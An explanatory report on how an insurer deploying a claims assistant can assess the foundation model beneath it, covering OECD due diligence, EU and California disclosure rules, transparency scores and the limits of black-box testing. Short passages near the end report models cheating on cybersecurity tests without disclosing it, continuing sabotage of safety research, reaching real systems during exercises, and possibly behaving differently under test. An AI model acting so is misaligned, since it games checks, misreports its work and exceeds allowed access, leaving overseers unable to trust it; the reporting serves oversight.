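# Downstream due diligence over foundation model providers and its limits

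## What is due diligence on a foundation model?

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that companies adapt or build into many different products. Most organisations that use AI get such a model through a chain of companies rather than training one themselves. A provider trains the model and sells access to it, an integrator builds a product on it, and a deployer uses that product with its own customers or staff. Due diligence is the continuing process by which a company finds, prevents and answers for harms linked to its business, including harms that begin with a supplier. A deployer does due diligence on a foundation model when it asks whether the model underneath its product is safe and what the provider did to make it safe.

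An insurer might buy a claims assistant from a software firm that did not train the underlying language model. The firm pays a provider for access to the model, writes its instructions, connects it to the insurer's policy documents and adds some filters. The assistant handles 2 million conversations a year with claimants. The insurer has never seen the model and has a contract only with the software firm. If the assistant wrongly tells a claimant that her policy excludes water damage, she will blame the insurer.

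The example is invented but plausible. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI. They relied heavily on outside companies, either buying finished products or building on models others had trained. Only 36% had customer-facing tools such as chatbots, and most of those were still trials, so an insurer with 2 million automated conversations a year is ahead of its peers.

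### Where the duty comes from

In AI supply chains, "due diligence" means checking for harm a business might do to people, whereas in a company takeover it means checking a purchase for risks to the buyer. The first meaning comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which create no new international law. They call on every company, whatever its size, to assess its effects on human rights, act on what it finds, track whether the action worked and tell outsiders about it. A company may do this as part of its ordinary risk management, but only if it considers risks to people as well as risks to itself.

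The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has a parallel text, the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which governments have addressed to companies as recommendations since 1976. In the current version, the OECD (2023) asks for due diligence on the environment, bribery, consumer interests and technology as well as human rights. The Guidelines are voluntary, but anyone can complain about a company to a government office called a National Contact Point. In the commentary, the OECD (2023) defines a "business relationship" to include companies beyond the first tier of suppliers, so the provider counts even if the insurer has no contract with it.

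A company's responsibility depends on whether it causes a harm, contributes to it, or is linked to it without contributing. John Ruggie (2016), who wrote the Guiding Principles, explained this distinction in a letter to the head of the International Labour Organization.

If the assistant turns down valid claims and the insurer lets the refusals stand, the insurer is causing harm and must stop and put things right. If the insurer instead pays the software firm a bonus for every claim that closes without a payout, and the firm tunes the assistant to wear claimants down, the insurer is contributing to harm. The OECD defines contribution as anything substantial that "causes, facilitates or incentivises" harm by somebody else. The insurer must then end its own part, help to remedy the damage and use its leverage (its power to change the other company's conduct) to address any remaining harm.

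Direct linkage is the weakest tie a company can have to a harm. Suppose the provider's contractor employs people to label disturbing text and gives them no psychological support. The insurer did not cause or encourage this, but its product relies on their work. It should use what leverage it has, but it does not owe the workers a remedy. The OECD adds that this duty is "not intended to shift responsibility" away from whoever caused the harm. Linkage can become contribution, however. In one of the OECD's AI scenarios, a company developing a skin-cancer detector buys labelled images from a supplier whose workers suffer the same harm. If the company keeps buying and does nothing, it may in time become a contributor, so never asking about working conditions is risky.

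Providers can also contribute to harm caused by their customers, and the test is whether they could have foreseen it. The OECD describes a firm that sells workplace surveillance software to an employer with a record of union busting. The seller contributes to the harm because the intended use was likely to hurt people and the customer's history made that more likely. The seller does not contribute if a university gets the software for a study and then uses it on its own staff. A foundation model has no single intended use, so this test will be hard to apply to the company that trained it.

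### The OECD's six steps for AI

In February 2026 the OECD applied this framework to AI in *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It sorts companies into three groups. Group 1 supplies inputs such as data, code, computing power, chips and money. Group 2 designs, builds, adapts, tests, releases or operates AI systems. Group 3 uses them in its own business. The insurer belongs in Group 3. The EU's AI Act calls such a company a "deployer", but the OECD uses "deploy" to mean making a system available to others. The software firm and the provider are both in Group 2, so the grouping does not separate the company that trained the model from the company that built a product on it. The groups can also overlap, so an insurer that retrained the model on its own claims files could be in Group 2 as well as Group 3.

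All three groups follow the same six steps, repeatedly and in parallel. For the insurer they come to something like this:

1. **Embed responsible conduct in policies and management.** Make a senior manager answerable for AI, keep a register of AI systems and screen suppliers before signing.
2. **Identify and assess harms.** List every use of AI in the company, pick out those where a mistake would be grave, widespread, irreversible or likely, and question the companies behind them.
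3. **Cease, prevent and mitigate harms.** Test the assistant where that is technically feasible, write expectations into the contract and press the supplier to fix what is wrong.
4. **Track results.** Go back to suppliers periodically and check that the fixes worked.
5. **Communicate.** Publish the main risks and the action taken on them.
6. **Remedy.** Where the insurer caused or contributed to a harm, restore the claimant as far as possible to where she would have been without it.

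A deployer depends most on other people in Step 2. The OECD lists what users should ask the developers of high-risk systems: which standards they have signed up to, which risks they have found and how they ranked them, what they have done about those risks, how they track the results, and how they provide remedy. If developers don't answer, users can turn to academic studies, safety ratings or reports by campaign groups, and should keep asking. Because these questions are mostly about process, a provider could answer all of them without giving the insurer a single failure rate. A provider also has grounds to give little detail, since the OECD does not expect companies to disclose information that would endanger their competitive position, except for what investors need. Some laws do require providers to share certain facts. The OECD also names foundation models as possible "control points"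 where customers could concentrate their checks, but acknowledges that customers may be unable to leave such a supplier.

OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied on the text for two years, welcomed the six steps and the emphasis on consulting affected people. It mainly objects that the guidance fails to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment. It also wanted the OECD to name repressive governments as potential misusers of AI. The OECD deliberately left out a full catalogue of risks, though it included a short box of high-risk uses borrowed from other frameworks. It calls its approach "risk-agnostic", so that the text will not become outdated, and expects each company to work out its own priorities. Leaving out the catalogue is reasonable for a provider with a safety team but a poor choice for an insurer without one, because step 2 only works if somebody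 knows what to look for.

Many companies do not yet know what due diligence on a foundation model involves. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) reports that many of the businesses consulted were still in the early stages of identifying how the AI they buy affects human rights. The study covers states and businesses that buy AI but do not develop it, and draws on consultations and more than 75 written submissions.

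### Three kinds of safety property

The question "Is the model safe?" is too broad to answer. It helps to break it into safety properties, which are facts about a model or its maker that bear on harm, and to sort these by the evidence that would show whether they hold.

Some due diligence questions concern how the model behaves in the deployer's own use, such as whether the assistant quotes the policy correctly or hands a distressed caller to a human. Experienced claims handlers could answer most of these by marking a sample of real conversations. The insurer holds those conversations, or can get them from the software firm, and it is the only company in the chain that knows the right answers. The provider, for example, has never read the policy. The evidence goes out of date, because the software firm can rewrite the assistant's instructions and the provider can update the model. Brundage,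 Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that findings about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

Testing can easily miss rare or hidden behaviour. Suppose that in one conversation out of every 100,000 the assistant encourages a desperate claimant to hurt himself. At 2 million conversations a year that is about 20 people, but a tester who tries a few hundred conversations will almost certainly see no such case. Other behaviour might appear only after an unusual trigger, or disappear during testing. The relevant evidence would be tests on an enormous scale, incident records pooled from all the model's customers, and study of the model's internal workings. The provider holds nearly all of this, because it has the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and whatever records it keeps across customers. Even the provider may not be able to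 settle the question. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers have only a limited ability to anticipate the risks of their own systems.

Due diligence can also cover the provider's conduct: what data it trained on and how it got them, how well it guards the weights against theft, and whether it monitors what its staff and its unreleased models do inside the company. The insurer can't establish any of this by prompting the claims assistant. It would need training records, security tests of the provider's own network, minutes of decisions and interviews with employees, all of which the provider controls. How much of this is the insurer's business is debatable. Mistreatment of data labellers is plainly linked to the insurer if they worked on the product it uses. An accident with another model that the provider never sold has no obvious link to claims handling, and the OECD's definition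 probably leaves it out, though a customer or regulator worried about the provider as a company might still ask the insurer about it.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use the words "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, but the differences matter when a supplier offers one in place of another. Brundage and colleagues define *evaluation* as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, and *verification* as confirming that a specific claim is true. They define an *audit* as a systematic, evidence-based examination in which a qualified party looks at an organisation's records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

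The insurer is evaluating the model when it scores 500 transcripts. Someone who checks the data pipeline to see whether the provider keeps its promise not to train on claimants' conversations is verifying that promise. An audit can include both evaluation and verification, and its examiner reports to people who cannot check for themselves. A provider's published test scores are an evaluation, not an audit, even if the tests are thorough and an outside laboratory ran some of them.

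Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that assess AI models, argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model it builds on. This seems right for rare behaviour and for the provider's conduct, since nobody downstream has the evidence. The claim is too strong for everyday behaviour, because an auditor can establish that the assistant reads flood exclusions correctly without knowing how the provider trained the model.

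### Why the buyer cannot leave it to the market

The insurer faces what economists call information asymmetry, because the seller knows more about quality than the buyer can find out. In "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how much damage this can do. In a simple version of his model, car quality q is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values her car at q and a buyer values it at 1.5q, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot see q. At a price p of 2 or less, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values that average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. At prices above 2 every owner will sell, but a buyer values the average car at only 1.5. As a result, no cars are sold at any positive price.

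The mechanism applies to safety too, since careful work costs money and a careless competitor can make the same claims for less. Brundage and colleagues expect this adverse selection in the market for advanced AI. The market for models has not collapsed, though. Buyers can observe price, speed and competence, and they choose models on that basis. Akerlof's argument implies that providers will spend too little on safety, which buyers can't observe. The comparison is also imperfect because Akerlof's seller knows the car's condition, whereas a model provider may be as unaware as its customers of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Requiring the provider to disclose everything it knows would not reveal that failure.

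Akerlof also described remedies, among them guarantees and brand names. These rely on the buyer eventually discovering bad quality, as the owner of a bad car soon does. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term *credence goods* for goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. Their standard example is a car repair, after which the car runs but the driver cannot tell whether the old part needed replacing. The insurer can judge the assistant's everyday behaviour, because wrong answers about flood cover turn up in complaints and transcripts, but the provider's conduct is mostly a credence good. The assistant could handle claims flawlessly for ten years while thieves held a copy of the model's weights. A guarantee against that theft would do the insurer little good, because the insurer would not know when to claim.

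## What are deployers told about a model's safety?

Providers know more about their models than their customers do, and the European Union and California have both passed laws requiring them to disclose some of this information. In the EU, however, most of the safety evidence goes to a regulator, and a deployer such as the insurer gets little beyond what the provider publishes.

### What the EU AI Act gives to customers

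The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a foundation model. *Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of these models to keep two sets of documents. One is a technical file that national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can request. The other is for integrators, the companies that intend to build the model into an AI system, such as the software firm behind the insurer's claims assistant.

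The documents a provider gives an integrator must provide "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable the integrator to meet its own duties under the Act. They must also cover at least the items in the European Commission's text of *Annex XII*. Providers can show that they comply by signing *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), a voluntary text written by independent experts. The Code includes a Model Documentation Form, which shows which entries are for the AI Office, national authorities or integrators. The word counts below are the form's recommendations.

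| What Annex XII requires | What integrators get through the form |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable types of AI system | Intended or restricted uses (200 words); suitable or unsuitable systems (up to 300 words) |
| Acceptable use policy | A link to the policy |
| Release date and methods of distribution | The dates, and the channels open to integrators |
| Interaction with outside hardware or software | Required hardware (100 words) |
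| Versions of relevant software | Required software (100 words) |
| Architecture and number of parameters | A general description (20 words) and a size range, such as 100 to 500 billion |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | A choice of text, images, audio, video or other |
| Licence | The type of licence |
| Technical means of integration | A general description (100 words) |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | A figure for each type |
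| Type, origin and curation of the data | Tick-boxes for type and origin; a description of curation (300 words) |

These items include no test results, so the software firm can find out how much text the model accepts at once but not how often it gives dangerous advice. The firm can also learn that the training data came partly from web crawling, but under the form, only the authorities receive any account of how the provider checked those data for bias or illegal material.

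Under the Code, an integrator can request any further information it needs to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations, and the provider must supply it, normally within 14 days. Such a request is probably the software firm's best legal tool. How often a model encourages self-harm is surely a relevant limitation for anyone building a claims assistant. But the provider can still refuse in order to protect trade secrets, and the Code does not specify who decides what an integrator "needs".

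The 14-day promise also binds only companies that signed that part of the Code. The European Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so both must show in some other way that they comply with Article 53. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documents unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

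Article 53 gives the insurer no right to any of these documents because the insurer only uses the assistant. It has to rely on the software firm, which may not be free to share them because the Code binds recipients to confidentiality. If the insurer had built its own assistant directly on the model, it would count as an integrator and could ask the provider for the documents.

The Act does more for deployers of "high-risk" systems, whose suppliers must give them instructions for use, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* explains. In insurance, however, the high-risk category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so an assistant that answers questions about water damage probably falls outside it. The insurer can at least read the summary of training content that every provider must publish.

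### What only the AI Office sees

Much better evidence exists for the most capable models, those with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Annex XI*, the technical file for such a model must include evaluation results, the methods behind them and a description of any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider prepares this file for the authorities, and integrators have no right to it.

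The Code adds a "Model Report", which signatories must give to the AI Office by the time they release a model, or within 15 business days of the release at the latest. The provider must explain why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, how large its safety margins are and what would invalidate that judgement. The report must include all relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that readers can check whether the scores are misleading. It also covers the limits of the safeguards, the protection of the model's weights and any available reports by outside evaluators.

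The AI Office gets all this without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The provider may first remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published.

A careful insurer would want much of this report for its evidence on rare behaviour and the provider's conduct. But the report concerns large-scale dangers, so even the AI Office would probably learn little from it about the model's wrong answers about flood cover.

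Incident reports also go to regulators. A signatory that learns its model was involved in a serious incident must tell the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. If a rival insurer's assistant, running on the same model, encourages a claimant to kill himself and he does, the provider has ten days to report the death, but the Code does not require it to warn its other customers. This gap seems more serious than any omission from Annex XII, because no single deployer can collect records of incidents at other companies for itself.

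### When the EU duties apply

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It did not change the main dates for foundation models. Under the amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the documentation duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026.

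Deployers of high-risk systems will have to wait longer for a legal right to instructions for use. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include life and health insurance pricing, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Even then, most systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. An insurer that buys a pricing system in 2026 and keeps it unchanged may therefore never get that right.

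### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It relies mainly on public disclosure, so deployers can read the same documents as anyone else. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

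SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not misstate whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Only California's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A customer therefore has more reason to trust a published safety report than an ordinary marketing claim, because the developer risks a penalty if it lies.

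This protection is narrow, because a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The earlier example of an assistant that encourages about 20 claimants a year to hurt themselves would not qualify. Even 200 claimants would not meet the threshold, because the harm would come from 200 separate conversations. If the provider lied about that failure rate, a customer would have to rely on other laws.

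### What providers publish in practice

Companies can publish more than the laws require. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the data, labour and computing power that go into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use after release. A company earns a point when it publishes enough information to satisfy an indicator, even if that information is unflattering.

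The researchers assessed one leading model from each company, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public material with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 89.4%. Companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. The models all date from the first half of 2025, so the scores are only a rough guide for a buyer choosing a model in late 2026.

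| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | not scored | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | not scored | 14 |
| xAI | not scored | 14 |

The spread of scores matters more to a buyer than the average of about 41. IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on data, labour and computing power, while Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none. Because competition and lawsuits affect all these companies, Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the difference is due to the companies' own choices. The top three mainly serve business customers, who take on some of the model's risk and have reason to ask questions. That may explain their higher scores, but Amazon also mainly serves businesses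 and scored only 39, and four companies are too few to prove the link. An insurer that prefers Anthropic, Google or OpenAI has to accept a score between 35 and 46.

Companies published least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, where they satisfied 15% of the indicators on average. They also published little about how customers use their models (25%), computing power (26%) and the models' effects on the economy and society (29%). The lack of information on usage matters to a deployer worried about rare failures.

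Companies report their models' capabilities much more readily than their risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from capability tests. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, and only IBM supplied the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat those risk tests. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards work. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so customers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memory. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies favor publishing capability results because good scores attract customers, whereas disclosing risks can lead to lawsuits.

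Even a good disclosure can be hard to use. IBM reported risk scores on a test called ATTAQ, where higher is better, including 0.81 for leaking personal information and 0.87 for deception. An insurer cannot turn 0.81 into an expected number of leaks in 2 million conversations with claimants. These scores are also for Granite 3.0, an earlier version than the one in the Index.

The Index counts only public information, so it may understate what a large customer can obtain under a confidentiality agreement. A small software firm may get little beyond the public record.

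### How much of the fall is real

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, mostly because the set of companies changed rather than because companies became more secretive. The four newcomers averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half the fall. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell by about six points.

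The way the researchers gathered information also changed. All nine of those companies prepared their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. A company that prepares its own report can earn points by disclosing something new, whereas the researchers can only find what is already public. For the seven that prepared reports in both years, the average score fell by less than two points, because sharp rises at IBM and Writer nearly offset large declines among the other five.

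The indicators also became stricter. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. In 2024 a company earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. The same disclosure could therefore score lower in 2025 than in 2024. Nobody has rescored the 2024 disclosures by the 2025 rules, so the number of points companies lost because of the change is unknown.

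Some companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed, which is better evidence of a retreat. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its energy use and the size of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. In 2024, Amazon promised to tell customers about new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. A year later, it had no public policy on versions for Titan's successor, Nova. Amazon's change probably matters most to deployers, because a new version can invalidate their tests.

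Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024. Documentation can also come late. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google significantly delayed the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, which led British lawmakers to question whether the company had kept its public commitments.

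### How information degrades on its way down the chain

The provider's disclosures reach the insurer through the software firm. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) represent this kind of chain as a graph. Each model or dataset is a point, with an arrow to anything built with it. A company usually knows what feeds directly into its product, and perhaps what lies one step further back. If it can see *m* steps upstream, any connection beyond that is a "hidden interaction".

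The insurer might see only one step of the supply chain. Suppose the software firm adds another vendor's safety filter to catch dangerous answers, and the filter is built on the same foundation model that writes the answers. The insurer believes it has two independent layers of protection, but a single blind spot in the model could make both fail. The documents it receives about each product could all be accurate without revealing that the products share a model.

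In their first case study, Hopkins and colleagues examined explanations of why an AI system reached a decision. They give the example of a hiring tool that depends on a candidate-scoring model, which depends on text extraction, which depends on software that reads scanned documents. If that software misreads a date, the hiring tool's explanation may correctly attribute a rejection to a low score but omit the error that caused the score. In both theory and experiments, they found that explanations became less faithful to what the system did as the chain got longer and as more components fed into it. As a rough illustration (not their formula), if each of three steps preserved 90% of what mattered and the losses multiplied, about 73% would remain at the end.

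The second case study by Hopkins and colleagues concerned fairness, which has several mathematical definitions. One requires equal approval rates across groups, and another requires equal error rates. They found that when an upstream model satisfied certain definitions, the models built on it faced a different trade-off between fairness and performance, even if downstream developers were aiming for another definition. Hopkins and colleagues do not take this as a reason to avoid fairness upstream, since ignoring it also has consequences downstream.

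The software firm can therefore be affected by a decision it never heard about. This is likely under the Code's form, because the provider explains why it made its main training choices only to the authorities, not to integrators. Hopkins and colleagues point out that downstream adjustments cannot reverse some upstream changes, so a customer that dislikes the result may have to change supplier.

A system card is the document in which a provider describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A software firm that builds an assistant for an insurer can forward the card in full, whereas an explanation may lose detail when passed on. But the provider tested the model before the firm built the assistant, so the card may describe something different from what the insurer's customers use.

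### Questionnaires and certificates

Buyers that cannot get test results often collect other paperwork from their suppliers. The simplest is a vendor questionnaire, in which the supplier answers questions about matters such as encryption, data retention and, increasingly, AI. A completed questionnaire shows only what the supplier said on that date, and the answers may not have been independently checked. Suppliers often have to answer questions about the underlying model by copying from the model provider's public documents, so the buyer learns little it could not have read itself. A questionnaire is still useful for facts the supplier does know, such as which model version it uses and whether it tests each update before switching.

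ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and the correction of problems. A certificate shows that an outside certification body found a management system that met the standard for the activities listed in the certificate's scope. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the standard contains no maximum failure rate for a model, so two providers could hold the same certificate even if one's model encouraged self-harm far more often than the other's.

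For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a supplier's controls using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the supplier can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, it also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six to 12 months, which makes the report much stronger evidence. A report that covers the right systems can give the insurer some confidence in how a supplier protects claimants' conversations, but it does not establish that the assistant gives safe or correct answers.

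A SOC 2 report can also mislead companies at the end of a supply chain, because a supplier can leave its own suppliers' controls out of it. Accountants call this the carve-out method. The insurer could receive a clean report on the software firm that covers none of the model provider's controls. It should check the list of excluded "subservice organizations" first.

A case from medical devices shows how a genuine certificate can mislead. The German company TÜV Rheinland assessed the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited the manufacturer eight times, always with notice, and never checked the business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010 French authorities discovered that the manufacturer had been using industrial silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the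 law at the time did not generally require certifiers to make surprise visits or to examine devices or records, although they had to act on evidence that something was wrong. An ISO 42001 certificate can similarly mislead a buyer who treats it as an assessment of the model, because the examiner assesses the company's management system.

### Would more disclosure help attackers and competitors?

Providers cite competition and security as reasons for withholding information. Google told Wan and colleagues that exact figures for computing power, combined with details of a model's architecture and data, could reveal its methods to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer the model. It also warned that disclosing data sources could help people poison them by planting material to corrupt a future model. For Anthropic, the explanation on 27 of the 100 indicators was a standard sentence about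 protecting competitive advantage and intellectual property.

The worry about competitors is plausible for training methods, which a rival could copy to save time and money. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business, but IBM has less to lose because it does not sell the most capable models. A provider facing copyright claims also has reason not to list its training data, whether or not the list would help a competitor.

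How much a disclosure weakens security depends largely on its level of detail. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues think disclosure at that level reduces security little, if at all. A description of a policy limiting staff access to the weights is much less useful to attackers than the layout of the network. Likewise, a list of prompts that get past a model's safeguards would help attackers a lot, but they could do little with the percentage of attempts that succeed.

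Most of what the insurer needs is relatively safe to disclose. It wants to know how often the model encourages self-harm, how much the safeguards reduce that rate, and whether either figure changed in the latest version. None of this would help a competitor train a better model. The objection to disclosure is much stronger for the full Model Report, which includes samples of dangerous outputs and describes where the safeguards fail. A provider can trust one regulator with that report, but if it sent the report to thousands of customers under confidentiality agreements, somebody would almost certainly leak it. Material that sensitive has to go to a few people who can examine it on the customers' behalf, such as independent auditors.

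## What can a deployer learn by testing the model?

A deployer that cannot get the provider's test results can still run its own tests. It usually has black-box access, meaning it can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs. For example, an insurer could get a test copy of a claims assistant from the software firm that supplies it and ask it thousands of questions. Such tests measure common failures well, but even a large number of them reveal little about rare ones.

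### Common failures

If the insurer's claims handlers check 500 randomly chosen real conversations and find a wrong answer about policy cover in 25, the insurer can estimate the error rate at 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 7%. At 2 million conversations a year, about 100,000 claimants would get wrong information. If an update later doubled the error rate to 10%, a second sample of 500 would have about an 85% chance of showing a statistically significant rise.

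Published scores are a poor substitute for testing a model on the deployer's own tasks. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) notes that outside monitors usually check models on multiple-choice or short-answer questions, whereas common uses such as dialogue and summarising need long answers. An insurer choosing between two assistants, for example, can give both the same 500 questions about its policies and see which makes fewer mistakes.

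A score can also be too high because the model found a shortcut. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model can appear to complete a difficult task by exploiting a flaw in the test. Every model it checked attempted to cheat, and the models did not reliably disclose this when asked. The insurer is fairly safe from this problem while people mark the answers. The risk is much greater for a company that lets an AI agent close claims and counts closed claims as successes.

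### Rare failures and the 3/n rule

A short calculation shows how little a clean set of tests can prove about rare failures. Suppose the assistant fails in a fraction *p* of conversations and the insurer runs *n* independent tests. The chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

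Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the insurer, which has 2 million conversations a year, the rule gives the following results.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 20,000 |
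| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 |

After 3,000 clean tests, the assistant could still be failing 2,000 claimants a year. The true number may be zero, but the insurer can't tell from the tests. If the assistant encouraged self-harm in one conversation out of 100,000, as in the earlier example, 3,000 tests would have only about a 3% chance of catching it. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 630.

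Establishing a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million tests, which is more than the assistant's real traffic in a year. At two minutes per conversation, marking them would take 100,000 hours, or about 60 people working for a year. The insurer could use another AI model as the marker, but it makes mistakes too. If it detects only half of the real failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*. If it wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000, a person would have to read 3,000 false alarms.

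Targeted testing can give a much lower upper bound on the failure rate when the insurer knows which conversations are risky. Suppose that one claimant in 100 is in distress and that the assistant encourages self-harm only in those conversations. If the insurer runs all 3,000 tests on distressed claimants and sees no failure, the upper bound is 1 in 1,000 for that group and 1 in 100,000 overall. The upper bound on failures per year falls from 2,000 to 20 with the same number of tests. But this works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. It would miss an unusual trigger in an ordinary question about a burst pipe.

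All these figures depend on three assumptions, each of which can fail: that the tests resemble real use, that the model doesn't change afterwards, and that it behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

### Do the tests resemble real use?

The 3/*n* rule assumes that each test is a random draw from the conversations the assistant will have in use, but few test sets are drawn that way. If the insurer writes 30 scripts and runs 100 slightly reworded versions of each, it gets 3,000 results, but the versions of one script will probably pass or fail together. In the worst case, the insurer learns no more than it would from 30 independent tests, and the upper bound is almost 10% instead of 0.1%.

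Real conversations are a better sample, but they only represent past use. A major flood could bring thousands of frightened claimants with questions that nobody asked the year before.

A model's behaviour can also depend on what has already happened in the conversation. UK AISI tested whether several Anthropic models would sabotage AI safety research and found no case of unprompted sabotage. When sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 continued it 3% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. If the insurer starts every test with a fresh conversation, it could miss what the assistant does after misleading a claimant.

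Providers have the same difficulty despite having far more resources. In September 2026 Anthropic published a study of four incidents in which its models got into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. It has since added one but thinks other gaps probably remain.

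### Is it still the same model?

A clean result applies only to the model the insurer tested. The software firm might later switch to a cheaper model, or the company that hosts the model might compress it to save money, for example by quantisation (storing the weights less precisely). The name on the invoice would stay the same in both cases.

Gao and colleagues looked for such changes in the summer of 2024. They chose four of Meta's Llama models because Meta publishes the weights, which let them run the originals themselves. Nine companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity, offered these models through 31 endpoints, services that each run one model for customers. Eleven of the 31 gave detectably different answers from the originals.

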